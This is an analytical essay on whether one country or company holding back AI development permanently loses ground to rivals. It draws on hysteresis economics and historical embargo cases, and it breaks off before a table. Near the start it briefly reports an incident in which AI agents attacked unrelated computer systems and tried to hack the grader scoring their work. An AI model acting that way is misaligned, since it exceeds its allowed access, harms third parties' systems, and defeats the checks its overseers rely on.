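# Does Unilateral AI Restraint Permanently Cede Position to Competitors?

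## The claim, and what "restraint", "position" and "permanent" mean

Unilateral restraint in artificial intelligence is a limit that one country or company puts on its own development, sale or release of AI, with no matching limit on its rivals. A government might forbid its laboratories to train larger models, or its chipmakers to sell to a foreign power. A company might decide not to release a finished model because it judges the model too dangerous. The usual objection is that rivals will take the restrained party's position and keep it, so a party that planned to pause for a year would lose its place permanently. Americans have raised much the same objection to grain embargoes and to limits on satellite exports and stem-cell research.

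### The dispute of September 2026

The most prominent recent round of the argument began with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow the rate at which their models gain capability. He gave two reasons. The first was that, since about the summer, AI systems had been doing a growing share of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, which he feared could outpace human understanding and control. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the grader that scored their work. He thought slowing down might give safety researchers "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability.

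His word for this was pacing, and he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The plan had three steps:

1. Embedded evaluators: each leading AI company gives outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, lasting access much like an employee's, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents.
2. Democratic coordination: companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
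3. Global coordination: the United States and other democracies try to reach terms with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard compliance is to verify.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone and asked governments to require it of the other companies. The remaining two steps need partners.

Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, answered within days. Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026) reports that he ruled out a moratorium on AI development because "we will lose our edge to China". But he also said of the companies, "If they want to slow it down, they should", and he favoured independent auditors. These positions are hard to reconcile, because if slower American development gives China the edge, it does so whether Congress or the companies ordered the slowdown. The best argument for Johnson's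 distinction is probably that a company can speed up again as soon as a rival comes close, while a statute takes time to repeal, but he did not make that argument. Amodei had also not asked for the moratorium that Johnson ruled out.

Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, had described even higher stakes a few days before the essay appeared. If China "were to pull away from us on AI", he said, "nothing else would matter". *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) also quotes him as saying that "there is no day after tomorrow" if Beijing wins. After the essay, he said that the laboratories must answer for what they build but that America had to stay ahead of China, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. President Trump likewise resisted calls for a slowdown on the grounds that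 it would help China catch up, according to *Bessent* (Sedensky, 2026).

Amodei and the officials disagree less about China than the headlines suggested. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), a critical commentary on the essay, quotes Amodei as agreeing with Bessent that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger", and paraphrases his condition that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead. Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, was firmer. It called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great and that safe AI is possible. Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He also proposed that legislation include speed limits to prevent full recursive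 self-improvement, and wanted talks with China to go together with "holding the line on export controls".

Few people ask for one country to stop alone. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue, an opponent keeps attacking a unilateral pause while the supporter tries to describe a treaty. The piece quotes the campaign group Pause AI, which wants an international pause that China also signs, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who rejects the idea that one country should halt and fall behind. The satire is fair about total halts, but it does not refute the objection, because a limit can be mutual towards one rival and unilateral towards another. If every American laboratory slowed under Amodei's second step, none would lose ground to the others, but all would be slowing unilaterally with respect to China. Refusals to sell chips or models are unilateral from the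 start, and several are already in force.

### The argument in four steps

Johnson and Bessent each gave a sentence or two, and neither laid out the reasoning. Written out in full, it runs:

1. Rivals will not slow down.
2. They will cover the gap before the restraint ends.
3. The party that held back cannot win the lost ground back at a bearable cost.
4. Therefore restraint cedes position permanently.

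The first premise looks right for now. Beijing dismissed the September calls as fear-mongering, and the dialogue it has since set up with Washington includes no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

The second premise depends on how long the restraint and the lead each last, so it cannot be true of restraint in general. A leader two years ahead who stops for three months is still ahead at the end. Amodei's condition addresses this premise, since a slowdown that stays within the lead never lets the rival draw level. One can still doubt that anybody measures the lead well enough to stay within it.

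The word "permanently" in the conclusion depends on the third premise, which gets the least attention. Even if rivals refuse to slow down and catch up during the restraint, the party that held back may recover once it resumes work. Suppose a country halts work for a year, a rival overtakes it in the tenth month, and the country's next model retakes the lead eight months after work restarts. The first two premises hold, but the country is behind for only ten months. Bauschard makes a similar point when he imagines an American company releasing the best model in September and a Chinese company releasing a better one in October.

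Johnson's remark covers only the first two premises, because he did not say that America could never regain a lost edge. Bessent's "no day after tomorrow" does imply that, but only if China were to "pull away", which describes a lead that keeps growing. America could be level for a while, or a few months behind, without that happening. An argument from Johnson's premise to Bessent's conclusion therefore needs separate evidence that losing the edge would lead to China pulling away.

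Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, comes nearer to a full version of the claim. He sees two ways to win, owning the freely downloadable model on which everyone else builds or reaching superintelligence first, and argues that Amodei's plan threatens both. These are different kinds of position, and each could be hard to win back for a different reason. Developers may be reluctant to rebuild their products on a new model, and the first party to reach superintelligence might prevent anyone else from catching up.

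### What a party holds back, and what it can lose

Much of the confusion comes from the word "slowdown". The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, finds "pacing" vague and notes it could cover many policies. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) lists some things a pace could refer to, including thresholds of model capability, the allocation of computing power, and how a company divides its resources between running current models and developing new ones. A laboratory could keep to one of these limits and break another.

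Four kinds of restraint need separate treatment, because they put different things at risk.

*Stopping research* means a party no longer adds to what it can do. This is the moratorium Johnson ruled out. The party's staff may leave and their skills may fade, and everything a rival learns in the meantime is a net gain for the rival.

*Slowing research* keeps the teams and equipment at work, so the party still advances, but less than it could have. Amodei's proposed speed limits are an example.

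*Refusing to sell* means giving up revenue while keeping the technology, and it need not affect research. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before the US Senate, said that since September 2025 the company had refused to serve companies anywhere in the world that have majority owners based in China or other restricted regions.

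*Holding back a finished product* happens after the laboratory has trained the model, which it can still use internally, perhaps to build the next one. The laboratory gives up customers and what it would have learned from them, so it may appear to outsiders to be falling behind even though its capability is not.

Amodei's first step doesn't fit neatly into any of these, because evaluators inside a company do not by themselves stop, slow or withhold anything. The company loses speed only if their findings lead it to delay. Anthropic's unilateral commitment in September was therefore a very mild test of whether restraint cedes position.

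Position means standing relative to rivals, and it too has to be split into separate measures. Bauschard asks "Lead in what?" and lists a dozen possible answers, from cyber offence to manufacturing and technical education. Four measures matter most for the question of displacement.

Market share is a party's portion of sales in a market. Capability lead is how far a party's best models are ahead of a rival's, often expressed in months. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts China's top models "several months or more" behind. Compute is the stock of chips, data centres and electricity a party uses to train and run models. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* treats compute separately from model intelligence, and attributes the democracies' "substantial lead" in compute partly to export controls.

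The last measure is customers' dependence, meaning how hard it would be for them to switch to another supplier. Dependence can grow with hardly any sales, because open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are often free. Developers can build thousands of products on a company's model while the company's share of revenue stays small. Leavy reports that users downloaded Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, three billion times in six months. Downloads measure reach but are only a loose sign of dependence, since a developer can drop a free model the day after downloading it. Even so, Bessent told Congress on the day of Johnson's remarks that America needed more open-source models to compete with China, as Revell (2026) reported in *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*. JPMorgan analysts quoted by Qi also distinguish between measures,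 saying that the United States still leads in capability while China competes on "cost, openness and distribution".

A single act can push two of these measures in opposite directions. When the United States bars the sale of advanced chips to China, American chipmakers lose customers and market share there. Chinese laboratories, which Brookings says are constrained by export controls and limited capital, have fewer chips, so the American lead in compute grows. A commentator who writes that Washington is giving up the Chinese chip market and one who writes that it is widening its lead can both be right. The chipmakers bear the loss, while the laboratories that compete with China's gain.

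This explains how people can favour one kind of restraint and oppose another without contradicting themselves. Amodei wants to keep chips from China and also to limit how far American laboratories slow down, and both aims serve the same capability lead. It also helps explain why lobbyists can use the race with China to support such different policies. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies using it to argue for military partnerships, lighter regulation and export controls, which are themselves a restraint on sales. None of that makes the claim false, but anyone who makes it should say which position they mean.

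### When a loss is lasting

Nobody can observe "forever", so a claim of permanent loss needs a test that can be checked against evidence. A loss of position counts as lasting displacement if it meets two conditions. The loss must persist after the party resumes work or reopens sales, and it must be one that would not have happened without the restraint.

An invented case shows why both are necessary. An exporter holds 60 per cent of a market, stops selling for one year, and five years after the stop began holds 45 per cent. The loss has plainly outlived the restraint. How much of it the restraint caused depends on the counterfactual, meaning the share that the exporter would have held in that fifth year had it never stopped selling:

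| Course of the exporter's share without the restraint | Share in year five without the restraint | Actual share | Loss due to the restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| Falling by 2 points a year | 50% | 45% | 5 points |
| Falling by 3 points a year | 45% | 45% | none |

Displacement at any date is the position the party would have held without the restraint minus the position it holds. It is lasting if it stays above zero well after the restraint ends. This measure can reveal losses that a before-and-after comparison would miss. If the exporter returns to 60 per cent of a market in which it would have reached 70 without the restraint, it appears to have recovered but is still 10 points short.

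The counterfactual is always an estimate. Researchers build it from the trend before the restraint, or from similar producers who kept selling, and they can disagree about it for decades. The four-step argument leaves it out. Its premises are that rivals advance and that those who held back do not regain the lost position, and its conclusion is that the restraint caused the loss. But a rival that was already gaining quickly might have caught up anyway.

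Whether a loss counts as permanent depends on the cost of reversing it as well as the time. The third premise includes a bearable cost because a supplier can nearly always win back some customers by cutting prices far enough, and a laboratory can nearly always spend more on research. People who warn of ceding the field mean something worse than a loss that takes two years and a modest subsidy to reverse.

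Unlike a lost lead in soybeans, a lead in AI lost for only a few months might do permanent harm, if the rival uses those months to do something that nobody can undo. In the passage that Bauschard quotes, Amodei warns of this kind of harm, saying that projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party could use a lead to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. On that view, it would make no difference if the model rankings recovered within a year. But the claim then needs a further premise about what a short lead allows its holder to do, and data on how fast market shares recover can't establish that premise.

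## Why a temporary withdrawal can have a lasting effect

Restraint cedes position permanently only if the party that held back cannot regain the lost ground at a bearable cost. If a supplier stops selling for two years and nothing else changes, its old customers should come back when it reopens, because they have the same reasons to prefer it as before. For the loss to last, something has to change during the absence and stay changed afterwards, such as the rival's factories, the rival's skill, the customers' equipment or people's trust in the supplier.

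Economists call an effect that persists after its cause is gone *hysteresis*. Most of their models of it are about firms and market share, so they apply most directly to refusals to sell. The part of the models that covers learning is also relevant to capability lead.

### Costs that a rival pays only once

A sunk cost is spending that a firm cannot recover by leaving the market, such as money spent on a specialised factory. A firm should consider this cost when deciding whether to enter, but not when later deciding whether to stay, because the money is gone either way.

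In *Hysteresis in Import Prices*, Baldwin (1988) built a model of trade on this asymmetry. A foreign firm that wants to sell in the United States must first pay for things like a dealer network and advertising. When the dollar is unusually strong, American sales are worth more in the firm's own currency, so an entry that would have lost money becomes profitable. When the dollar falls back, the firm would no longer choose to enter, but it has already paid to do so, and it stays as long as its sales cover its running costs. Baldwin called this the beachhead effect, since landing on a beach is harder for an army than holding it. The effect requires a large enough swing in the currency, because a small one does not make entry worthwhile.

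The evidence for the model is decent but indirect. Baldwin found that the relationship between the exchange rate and American import prices shifted in the 1980s, as one would expect if the strong dollar had brought in new foreign competitors. He was less sure of this explanation in the working paper, because the data broadly supported both the beachhead model and an alternative, and neither alone could account for all the evidence.

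*Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (Dixit, 1989) models when firms enter and leave a market if they do not know how prices will change. If a firm were certain that today's price would last, it would enter once the price covered its running costs plus the interest on the entry cost, and it would leave once the price no longer covered its running costs (less the interest on any cost of leaving). Uncertainty pushes these two trigger prices further apart. A firm outside the market gains by waiting because it may avoid a bad investment, and a firm inside gains by staying because it may avoid having to pay to enter again. Between the two triggers, a firm is in the market only if it was there already. Dixit calculated that the gap was significant even when sunk costs were small. *Investment and Hysteresis* (Dixit, 1992) uses the same reasoning to explain why companies often absorb operating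 losses for long periods before they close.

### When does a rival enter, and when does it stay?

Suppose a rival must spend 100, which it can't recover, to enter a market. After running costs, it earns 30 a year while the first supplier is absent and 5 a year once that supplier returns. It discounts future earnings at 10 per cent a year.

If the supplier never leaves, a rival that enters would earn 5 a year indefinitely, which is worth 5/0.10 = 50 today. Entry costs 100, so the rival stays out.

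Now suppose that the rival expects the supplier to be away for T years. Let d be today's value of 1 received in T years, so that d = 1/1.1^T. Earnings of 30 a year for T years are worth 300 × (1 − d), and earnings of 5 a year from then on are worth 50 × d. Entry pays if

300 × (1 − d) + 50 × d > 100.

The two sides are equal when d = 0.8, which gives a T of about 2.3 years. The rival enters if it expects the absence to last longer than that. When the first supplier returns, the rival stays because it earns 5 a year by staying and nothing by leaving, so an absence of less than three years can permanently reduce the first supplier's market share.

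The 2.3 years is an *expected* absence. If the rival expects the supplier to be away for three years and builds its factory at once, the supplier gains little by returning after six months. A supplier could also stay away for four years without triggering entry if everyone believed throughout that it would be back within twelve months. *Expected Exchange Rate Movement and Forward-Looking Importers* (Li and Zhao, 2014) found evidence that importers facing sunk costs respond to the exchange rates they expect.

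The result also depends heavily on what the rival can earn after the supplier returns. If the rival would then lose 5 a year instead of earning 5, it would leave as soon as the supplier came back, and the supplier's loss would be temporary. Entry would also be harder to justify, because the rival would have to recover its whole 100 during the absence, which takes about 4.3 years at 30 a year.

At the other extreme, a rival that could earn more than 10 a year against the first supplier would enter even if that supplier never withdrew, because those earnings would be worth more than the entry cost of 100 (10/0.10 = 100). A withdrawal might bring its entry forward by a few years, but it would not be why the supplier lost share in the long run. The same is true if a government that wants a domestic industry pays more than half of the entry cost. The rival's own outlay then drops below 50, and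 it enters whether or not the first supplier withdraws.

In this simple version, sunk costs produce lasting displacement only when the rival's later earnings are between zero and 10. Such a rival can survive competition with the first supplier but would not have entered the market while that supplier was there. I think people who warn about ceding markets often have in mind a much stronger rival, which would probably have entered even if the first supplier had stayed.

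By Dixit's reasoning, a rival that is unsure when the supplier will return should enter only if it expects to do better than break even, and should tolerate modest losses before it leaves. The 1989 paper *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* adds that the range of conditions in which the outcome depends on history tends to widen as sunk costs grow, and that entrenched firms are more likely to leave when changes in the market are persistent. A rival therefore has good reason to sit out the losses if it expects another withdrawal, but little if it thinks the first supplier is back permanently.

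### What a reputation for withdrawing does

Before a supplier first withdraws, its customers and rivals may never have considered the possibility. Afterwards they may expect it to happen again, and that changes the calculation. Suppose that, once the supplier is back, the rival expects it to be absent again in one year out of ten. In those years the rival earns 30 instead of 5, so its later earnings average 7.5 a year:

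| How often the rival expects the supplier to be absent again | Rival's average yearly earnings after the return | Value of those earnings at the return | Expected first absence that triggers entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 5 | 50 | 2.3 years |
| One year in twenty | 6.25 | 62.5 | 1.8 years |
| One year in ten | 7.5 | 75 | 1.2 years |
| One year in five | 10 | 100 | none needed |

In the last row, the rival breaks even by entering while the first supplier is still in the market, but only because it expects enough interruptions later.

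A temporary loss can also become a lasting one if a rival expects the supplier to withdraw again. The rival that loses 5 a year while the supplier is in the market would normally leave when the supplier returns. But if it expects the supplier to be absent one year in six, it stays, because it would average a small profit of about 0.8 a year.

Customers make a similar calculation. A manufacturer that would lose 200 in an interruption, and puts the chance of one at 5 per cent a year, should be willing to pay up to 10 a year more for a source it trusts. The returning supplier may therefore lose the order even if its product is better and its price lower. To win customers back, it has to behave reliably for years, or offer a discount or a binding contract.

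### Learning, and customers who have changed over

A rival can also gain by getting better at the work while a competitor is away. Paul Krugman modelled this in his 1987 paper *The Narrow Moving Band, the Dutch Disease, and the Competitive Consequences of Mrs. Thatcher*. In his model, a country's productivity in an industry rises with how much it has already produced there, so existing patterns of trade reinforce themselves. A temporary tariff or an overvalued currency can still move an industry permanently if it lasts long enough for the new producer to build up experience.

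In a hypothetical market, a producer's unit cost falls by 20 per cent each time it doubles its total output. One supplier has made 400 units and has a unit cost of 64. Its rival has made 100 units and has a unit cost of 100, so the supplier can undercut it. The supplier then withdraws, and the rival makes 100 units a year. If the supplier returns after one year, the rival's unit cost is 80 and the supplier can still undercut it. If the supplier returns after three years, the rival has also made 400 units and has a unit cost of 64, so the supplier no longer has a cost advantage.

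Here the *actual* length of the absence matters, because the rival learns from what it has produced. The two mechanisms can work together. A rival may enter because it expects a long absence, and then learn enough to make a profit later, when it would otherwise have lost 5 a year.

Learning is the mechanism that most directly affects a capability lead, because a laboratory that stops research misses experience that its rivals continue to gain. AI systems that help build their successors could make that learning much faster.

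Customers' switching costs help protect a supplier during a short absence but make a long one more damaging. Suppose a factory must spend 50 on new equipment and training to use a rival's product, which is equivalent to 5 a year at 10 per cent interest. If the absence will be short, the factory may prefer to run down its stocks and wait. Once it has spent the 50, however, it would face a similar bill to change back, so the first supplier must be at least 5 a year cheaper to win the order.

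### The pull of underlying costs

A supplier's absence does not affect some advantages, such as cheap energy, good soil, a large home market or a skilled workforce. Economists often call these fundamentals. If they favour the first supplier, they work against a lasting effect, because customers have a reason to return whenever a contract expires or a machine wears out.

The sunk-cost mechanism in particular weakens over time. The worked example assumes that the rival's 100 buys a factory that never wears out. Real factories wear out, and when this one needs replacing, the rival must again decide whether to spend 100 to earn 5 a year, which isn't worth it. A beachhead that consists only of equipment should therefore last about as long as the equipment. For displacement to last for generations, the rival must have acquired something that renews itself, and skill is the obvious candidate.

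Theory alone cannot show which force is stronger, but there have been natural experiments, in which an outside event hit some places or products much harder than others for reasons unrelated to their commercial prospects.

### French spinners under Napoleon's blockade

To weaken Britain, Napoleon closed the ports of continental Europe to British goods in late 1806. He had no particular wish to help French cotton spinners, and he disliked their reliance on imported raw cotton. When the blockade began, machine-spun yarn cost at least twice as much in Paris as in London, and French spinners blamed British competition for their difficulties.

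Juhász (2018), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, used the blockade to test whether keeping out the leading supplier for a few years could establish an industry permanently. Smugglers still brought British yarn into France, but by roundabout routes. Southern Europe was much easier to enter than the north, so yarn became harder to bring to northern France, despite its closeness to Britain, while much less changed for the south. Juhász could therefore compare regions of the same country where British competition fell by very different amounts.

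In the 2015 version of the paper, Juhász measured this for 88 departments, the administrative districts of the French Empire. The average effective distance to London rose from 379 to 1,055 kilometres, counting each kilometre by sea as 0.15 kilometres by land because shipping was much cheaper. Between 1803 and 1812, the number of mechanical spindles in the Empire rose from 380,000 to about 1.4 million. Growth was strongest along the English Channel, where trade with Britain had become most difficult. On the Spanish border, where smuggling was easy, capacity fell. Wool spinning and leather tanning showed no similar pattern, so a general boom in the north is an unlikely explanation.

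The effect outlasted the blockade by more than seventy years. Each extra spindle that a department had in 1812 because of its protection led to two or three extra spindles in 1840, and five or six in 1887. The whole French industry also grew, from roughly a million spindles in 1812 to three times as many by 1840 and nearly five times as many by 1887. So the protected regions seem to have roughly kept the share that the blockade gave them.

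Leftover machinery cannot explain this, because an early spinning machine cost about seven times a spinner's weekly wage and wore out in roughly ten years. Juhász also found that by 1840 firms were more productive in departments where the blockade had led to more spinning in 1812. The pattern fits models of learning by doing like Krugman's, although other benefits of being near similar firms could also produce it. In the commentary *The Napoleonic blockade & the infant industry argument*, the economic historian Pseudoerasmus (2016) considers the clustering the most interesting result, since French mills had been far more scattered before the blockade.

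Britain never fully returned, because France put up tariffs against British cotton goods after the war, so some of the persistence might have disappeared under free trade. Exports suggest that not all of it would have, since French tariffs gave foreign buyers no reason to choose French cloth. France had been a net importer of cotton goods before the wars and was a net exporter by the end of the blockade, and by 1828 cotton goods made up 7.5 per cent of its exports. The wider economic benefit faded, however. Industrial output per head was higher in the protected regions in 1860, but Juhász could detect no effect by 1896.

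Britain still dominated the cotton industry throughout the nineteenth century; Juhász was comparing French regions with one another. A supplier can permanently lose customers in one market and keep its global position, so even this unusually clear case of hysteresis falls well short of showing that whoever steps back loses the lead.

Juhász has also warned against applying the result too freely today. In an article by the American Economic Association (2018), she said that temporary protection helps only countries that are behind the technological frontier, and that companies now move technology and people across borders much more easily. The frontier condition often holds when a leader withdraws, because its rival is by definition a follower. Easier movement of technology means that a follower may not need the leader's absence to learn, and that a returning leader can more easily acquire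 what the follower has worked out.

### British mills without American cotton

Fifty years later, British spinners lost their main supplier. In 1860, the American South provided 77 per cent of Britain's raw cotton and India provided 17 per cent. After the American Civil War began in April 1861, the Union navy blockaded the Southern ports. The Confederate government also tried to hold cotton back to force Britain to intervene, so part of the shortage came from a deliberate embargo. British cotton output fell by as much as half.

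*Necessity Is the Mother of Invention* (Hanlon, 2015) studies how inventors responded to the switch to Indian cotton. This cotton was a poor substitute because its fibres were shorter, its seeds were hard to remove, and middlemen added dirt and salt water to increase the weight. Mills needed better machines for removing seeds, opening the compressed fibres and cleaning them. The accepted version of the paper reports that patents for these machines rose from 4–6 per cent of the relevant group of textile patents before the war to more than 15 per cent during it. In four years, Dobson & Barlow, a large manufacturer, went through four designs of cotton gin, the machine that removes the seeds. Waste from spinning Indian cotton fell by an estimated 19–30 per cent between 1862 and 1868.

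Anyone applying the theory in 1863 would have predicted a lasting loss for the South. Mill owners had sunk money into new equipment, and inventors had greatly improved the substitute. People also expected a long absence, since many doubted the South could produce as much without slavery. *The Economist* wrote in August 1862 that Southern cotton would be scarcer and more expensive "for some time to come and perhaps for ever". In a 2013 draft, Hanlon described a shock that was temporary but that people at the time believed might be permanent.

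Yet India's share of British cotton imports was back to its pre-war level by the late 1870s. The new patents fell even sooner, to 6 per cent of the group by 1867. American cotton was still better for most purposes, and the mills went back to it as Southern production recovered.

American cotton exports to Britain stayed low through 1870 and took more than ten years to recover. It is hard to say how much of the delay came from mills that had adapted to Indian cotton and how much from the South's defeat and the end of slavery. I suspect the South's troubles account for most of it, because a mill that could get good American cotton had little reason to refuse it.

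Some of the changes lasted. The relative price of Indian cotton recovered during the war and stayed at or above its pre-war level until 1874, even though Indian cotton was more plentiful than before, because the new machines had made it more useful. India also kept its exports high through most of the 1870s by selling to continental Europe after the Suez Canal opened in 1869. In 1886 Thomas Ellison, a historian of the trade, wrote that the shortage had given Europe "a permanent increase in supply". The South faced a stronger competitor than before the war, but it regained its share of the British market.

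### Japanese cities after the bombing

The most striking evidence of recovery comes from Japanese cities bombed by the Allies in the Second World War. *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (Davis and Weinstein, 2002) studies how these cities changed after the bombing, one of the largest shocks to the relative size of cities in history. If cities are large mainly because people and businesses want to be near one another, a city that loses enough of them might never recover. If growth is purely random, every loss is permanent. If harbours, rivers and flat land determine where people live, a city should return to its former relative size once the bombing stops.

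Most of the cities had returned to their old rank within about fifteen years. Davis and Weinstein also found great stability over much longer periods, in data that go back 8,000 years. The ranking of Japan's regions by population density in 1600 had a correlation of 0.83 with the ranking in 1998, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They concluded that geography largely determines which places are dense, while the advantages of size help determine how much denser they are than the rest.

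A city's population might recover from a shock while particular industries moved away for good. To test this, Davis and Weinstein (2008), in *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure*, studied eight manufacturing industries in 114 Japanese cities. They rejected the hypothesis that a large enough shock could push an industry into a new, equally stable pattern.

I would not lean too heavily on the comparison between Hiroshima and a supplier that withdraws. Survivors had homes, land and family ties to return to, whereas customers have no such attachment to a chip company. Also, no rival invested in replacing Hiroshima in the expectation that it would be absent for a few years. The city's recovery shows that a huge temporary loss of capacity need not have a permanent effect, but it is weaker evidence about a loss that a rival has invested in exploiting.

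Geography may not fully explain the recovery even in Japan. *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure*, a later block-by-block study of Hiroshima, finds that the destroyed centre was again the city's main hub within five years, and that the observed advantages of the site do not explain this. A plausible reason is that people expected the centre to revive and so rebuilt there, which made the expectation come true. If so, expectations can help a damaged place recover, much as they can help a rival enter when a return is in doubt.

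The French spinners and the American planters seem to differ in where their advantages came from. Neither coal nor fast-flowing streams had much effect on where French spinning grew during the blockade, since most machines were probably still worked by hand, so experience could determine where the industry grew. The American South had better cotton plants and a better-organized trade, and India gained neither during four years of war. Advantages in AI come mostly from skill and accumulated equipment, which makes the spinners the more worrying precedent. But AI techniques spread quickly, so any advantage from experience would probably be less durable than theirs.

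### Five questions to ask of each case

A history of a restraint usually records that sales fell and a rival grew. To find out whether the restraint caused a lasting loss, one has to ask:

1. *How long did people expect the absence to last?* Rivals and customers invest according to the end date they believe in. An open-ended ban can therefore do more damage in six months than a suspension with a credible end date does in a year.

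2. *Did substitutes exist?* If customers can get an adequate substitute at once, the supplier loses sales immediately, though customers who switched easily may also switch back easily. If the only substitute is poor, as Indian cotton was, the supplier has more time, but customers and inventors have a strong reason to improve it.

3. *Did rivals have to sink costs?* A rival that sells from spare capacity has nothing to protect when the supplier returns. One that has built a plant or trained a workforce will stay for as long as it covers its running costs, and perhaps longer.

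4. *Did underlying costs favour the rival?* If they did, the rival would probably have gained share anyway, and the restraint at most hurried it along. If they strongly favoured the first supplier, the loss should reverse. Lasting displacement is most likely when the two are close, or when the rival's costs fall with experience.

5. *Did people believe that the supplier had returned for good?* A supplier can reopen its sales office in a day, but customers who expect another interruption will keep a second source and rivals will keep their plants. Long-term contracts, legal limits on future bans and years of uninterrupted supply are the kinds of evidence that could persuade them otherwise.

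## Embargo or underlying trend: US soybeans in 1973 and grain in 1980

In June 1973 the United States, which then grew about 70 per cent of the world's soybeans, stopped exporting them. It lifted the last controls about three months later. Brazil now plants more soybeans than the United States and exports about twice as many, and farm economists often trace its rise to the embargo. If they are right, a very short restraint made the leading supplier lose its position for half a century.

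### How the embargo came about

In the early 1970s farmers fed their livestock partly on meal made from Peruvian anchovies. The anchovy fishery had provided a fifth of the world's fish catch, according to Earth Policy Institute's *The Brazilian Dilemma* (2004), and its collapse in 1972 left a serious shortage of protein feed. Soybean meal was the obvious replacement, but bad weather damaged the American soybean harvest that same year. Prices rose, but a devaluation of the dollar in early 1973 shielded foreign buyers from part of the increase, so they kept buying. By June, American farmers were getting a record $10 a bushel, three times the low of the previous autumn, according to *Agriculture in Brazil and Argentina* (2001), a study by the US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service.

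In June 1973, President Nixon banned exports of soybeans, cottonseed and their products to hold down inflation. The government soon replaced the ban with export licences and extended them to most other oilseeds. American prices fell, and prices abroad rose sharply for a few weeks. By 1 October the administration had ended the controls, because the new crop was turning out larger than expected.

Japan reacted badly to the 1973 embargo because it imported 97 per cent of its soybeans and relied on American farmers for 90 per cent, and the United States had cancelled contracts without consulting it. *Trade Conflicts and Long-Term Consequences* (Colussi, Coppess and colleagues, 2025) describes how Japan then made food security a goal of national policy. Through its new development agency, JICA, it began a long programme of investment in the Cerrado, a vast savannah in central Brazil whose poor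 soils had prevented large-scale farming. The European Community also responded, with large subsidies for its own oilseed growers.

### Did it create Brazil's soybean industry?

Colussi and colleagues think the embargo had lasting effects, which they illustrate with acreage. Between 1977 and 2024, Brazil's soybean area grew from 19 million acres to 117 million, while the American area grew from 58 million to 86 million. They concede that the correlation may not be causal.

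The acreage figures are weak evidence about the embargo's effect. They start four years after it, so we cannot tell from them whether Brazil's growth sped up in 1973. They also extend past 2018, when China put a 25 per cent tariff on American soybeans in retaliation for American tariffs. Since 2017, Brazil's soybean exports have risen by almost 40 per cent, while America's have stayed at around 2 billion bushels. Some of Brazil's recent expansion is therefore a result of China's tariff rather than the embargo.

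Brazil grew about 0.5 million tons of soybeans in 1964, according to Ray's *Japan's 21-year aid program helped put Brazil on the soybean map*. It was growing 1 million tons by 1969 and 15 million by 1980. Most of that growth came before Japan had lent any money. In 1973, Brazil already had 17 per cent of world exports of soybeans and soybean products, according to Cunha and Farias (2009) in *Diversificação esquecida?*, a study of how soybeans became important in Brazil's trade.

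Brazil's government had encouraged soybean farming since the 1960s, mostly for domestic reasons. It wanted to stop spending scarce foreign currency on imported vegetable oil, keep food cheap and settle the interior. In 1962 it began paying wheat farmers nearly double the world price, and many of them planted soybeans as a second crop on the same land. After a series of frosts, it paid coffee growers to clear their trees, and soybeans usually replaced them. From 1965 it also subsidised farm credit. Between 1970 and 1990 soybean producers received nearly $28 billion of official credit, at interest rates that averaged 12.5 per cent below inflation. *Brazilian soybeans* (Hillman and Faminow, 1987) describes a government that intervened at every level of the industry, from production to export.

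Soybean prices then more than doubled between 1972 and 1973, and many farmers in southern Brazil switched to soybeans from maize, cotton and other crops. Cunha and Farias consider the world price the main short-run cause of this expansion. Prices would have reached a record even without the embargo, since the anchovy failure and the poor American harvest had already caused the spike that led the US to impose it. The embargo can therefore account for only a little of the increase.

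Brazil was not a reliable alternative to the United States at first. Its government worried that farmers were abandoning food crops and pushing up inflation, so it limited soybean exports with quotas and licences for four years running. Cunha and Farias believe that these limits held back Brazil's expansion while they lasted. Yet Brazil's share of world exports of soybeans and their products reached 40 per cent by 1985, in a market that had tripled, so the limits plainly did no permanent damage to its position.

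### When the Japanese money arrived

The usual account is strongest on Japan's programme in the Cerrado (PRODECER), because nobody doubts that the embargo helped to prompt it. The Japanese and Brazilian governments announced in September 1974 that they intended to cooperate, then spent five years on surveys, negotiations and setting up companies. Lending began in 1979, and the last phase ended in March 2001.

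The whole programme cost $562.9 million, according to JICA's *Contents and Achievements of PRODECER*, part of a joint Japanese and Brazilian evaluation. Japan provided half of the money for the first two phases and 60 per cent for the third, or about $295 million over 22 years. The evaluation's breakdown by phase does not support the billions of dollars of investment that Colussi and colleagues describe, at least for the settlement projects. The breakdown excludes technical assistance, which would make Japan's total contribution somewhat larger.

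Even so, Brazil itself spent far more than Japan. Its interest subsidy to soybean farmers averaged nearly $200 million a year between 1970 and 1990, so about eighteen months of the subsidy equaled what Japan put into PRODECER in 22 years.

The land tells a similar story. The table sets the USDA's figures for Brazil's soybean area beside the land that PRODECER had opened for all crops:

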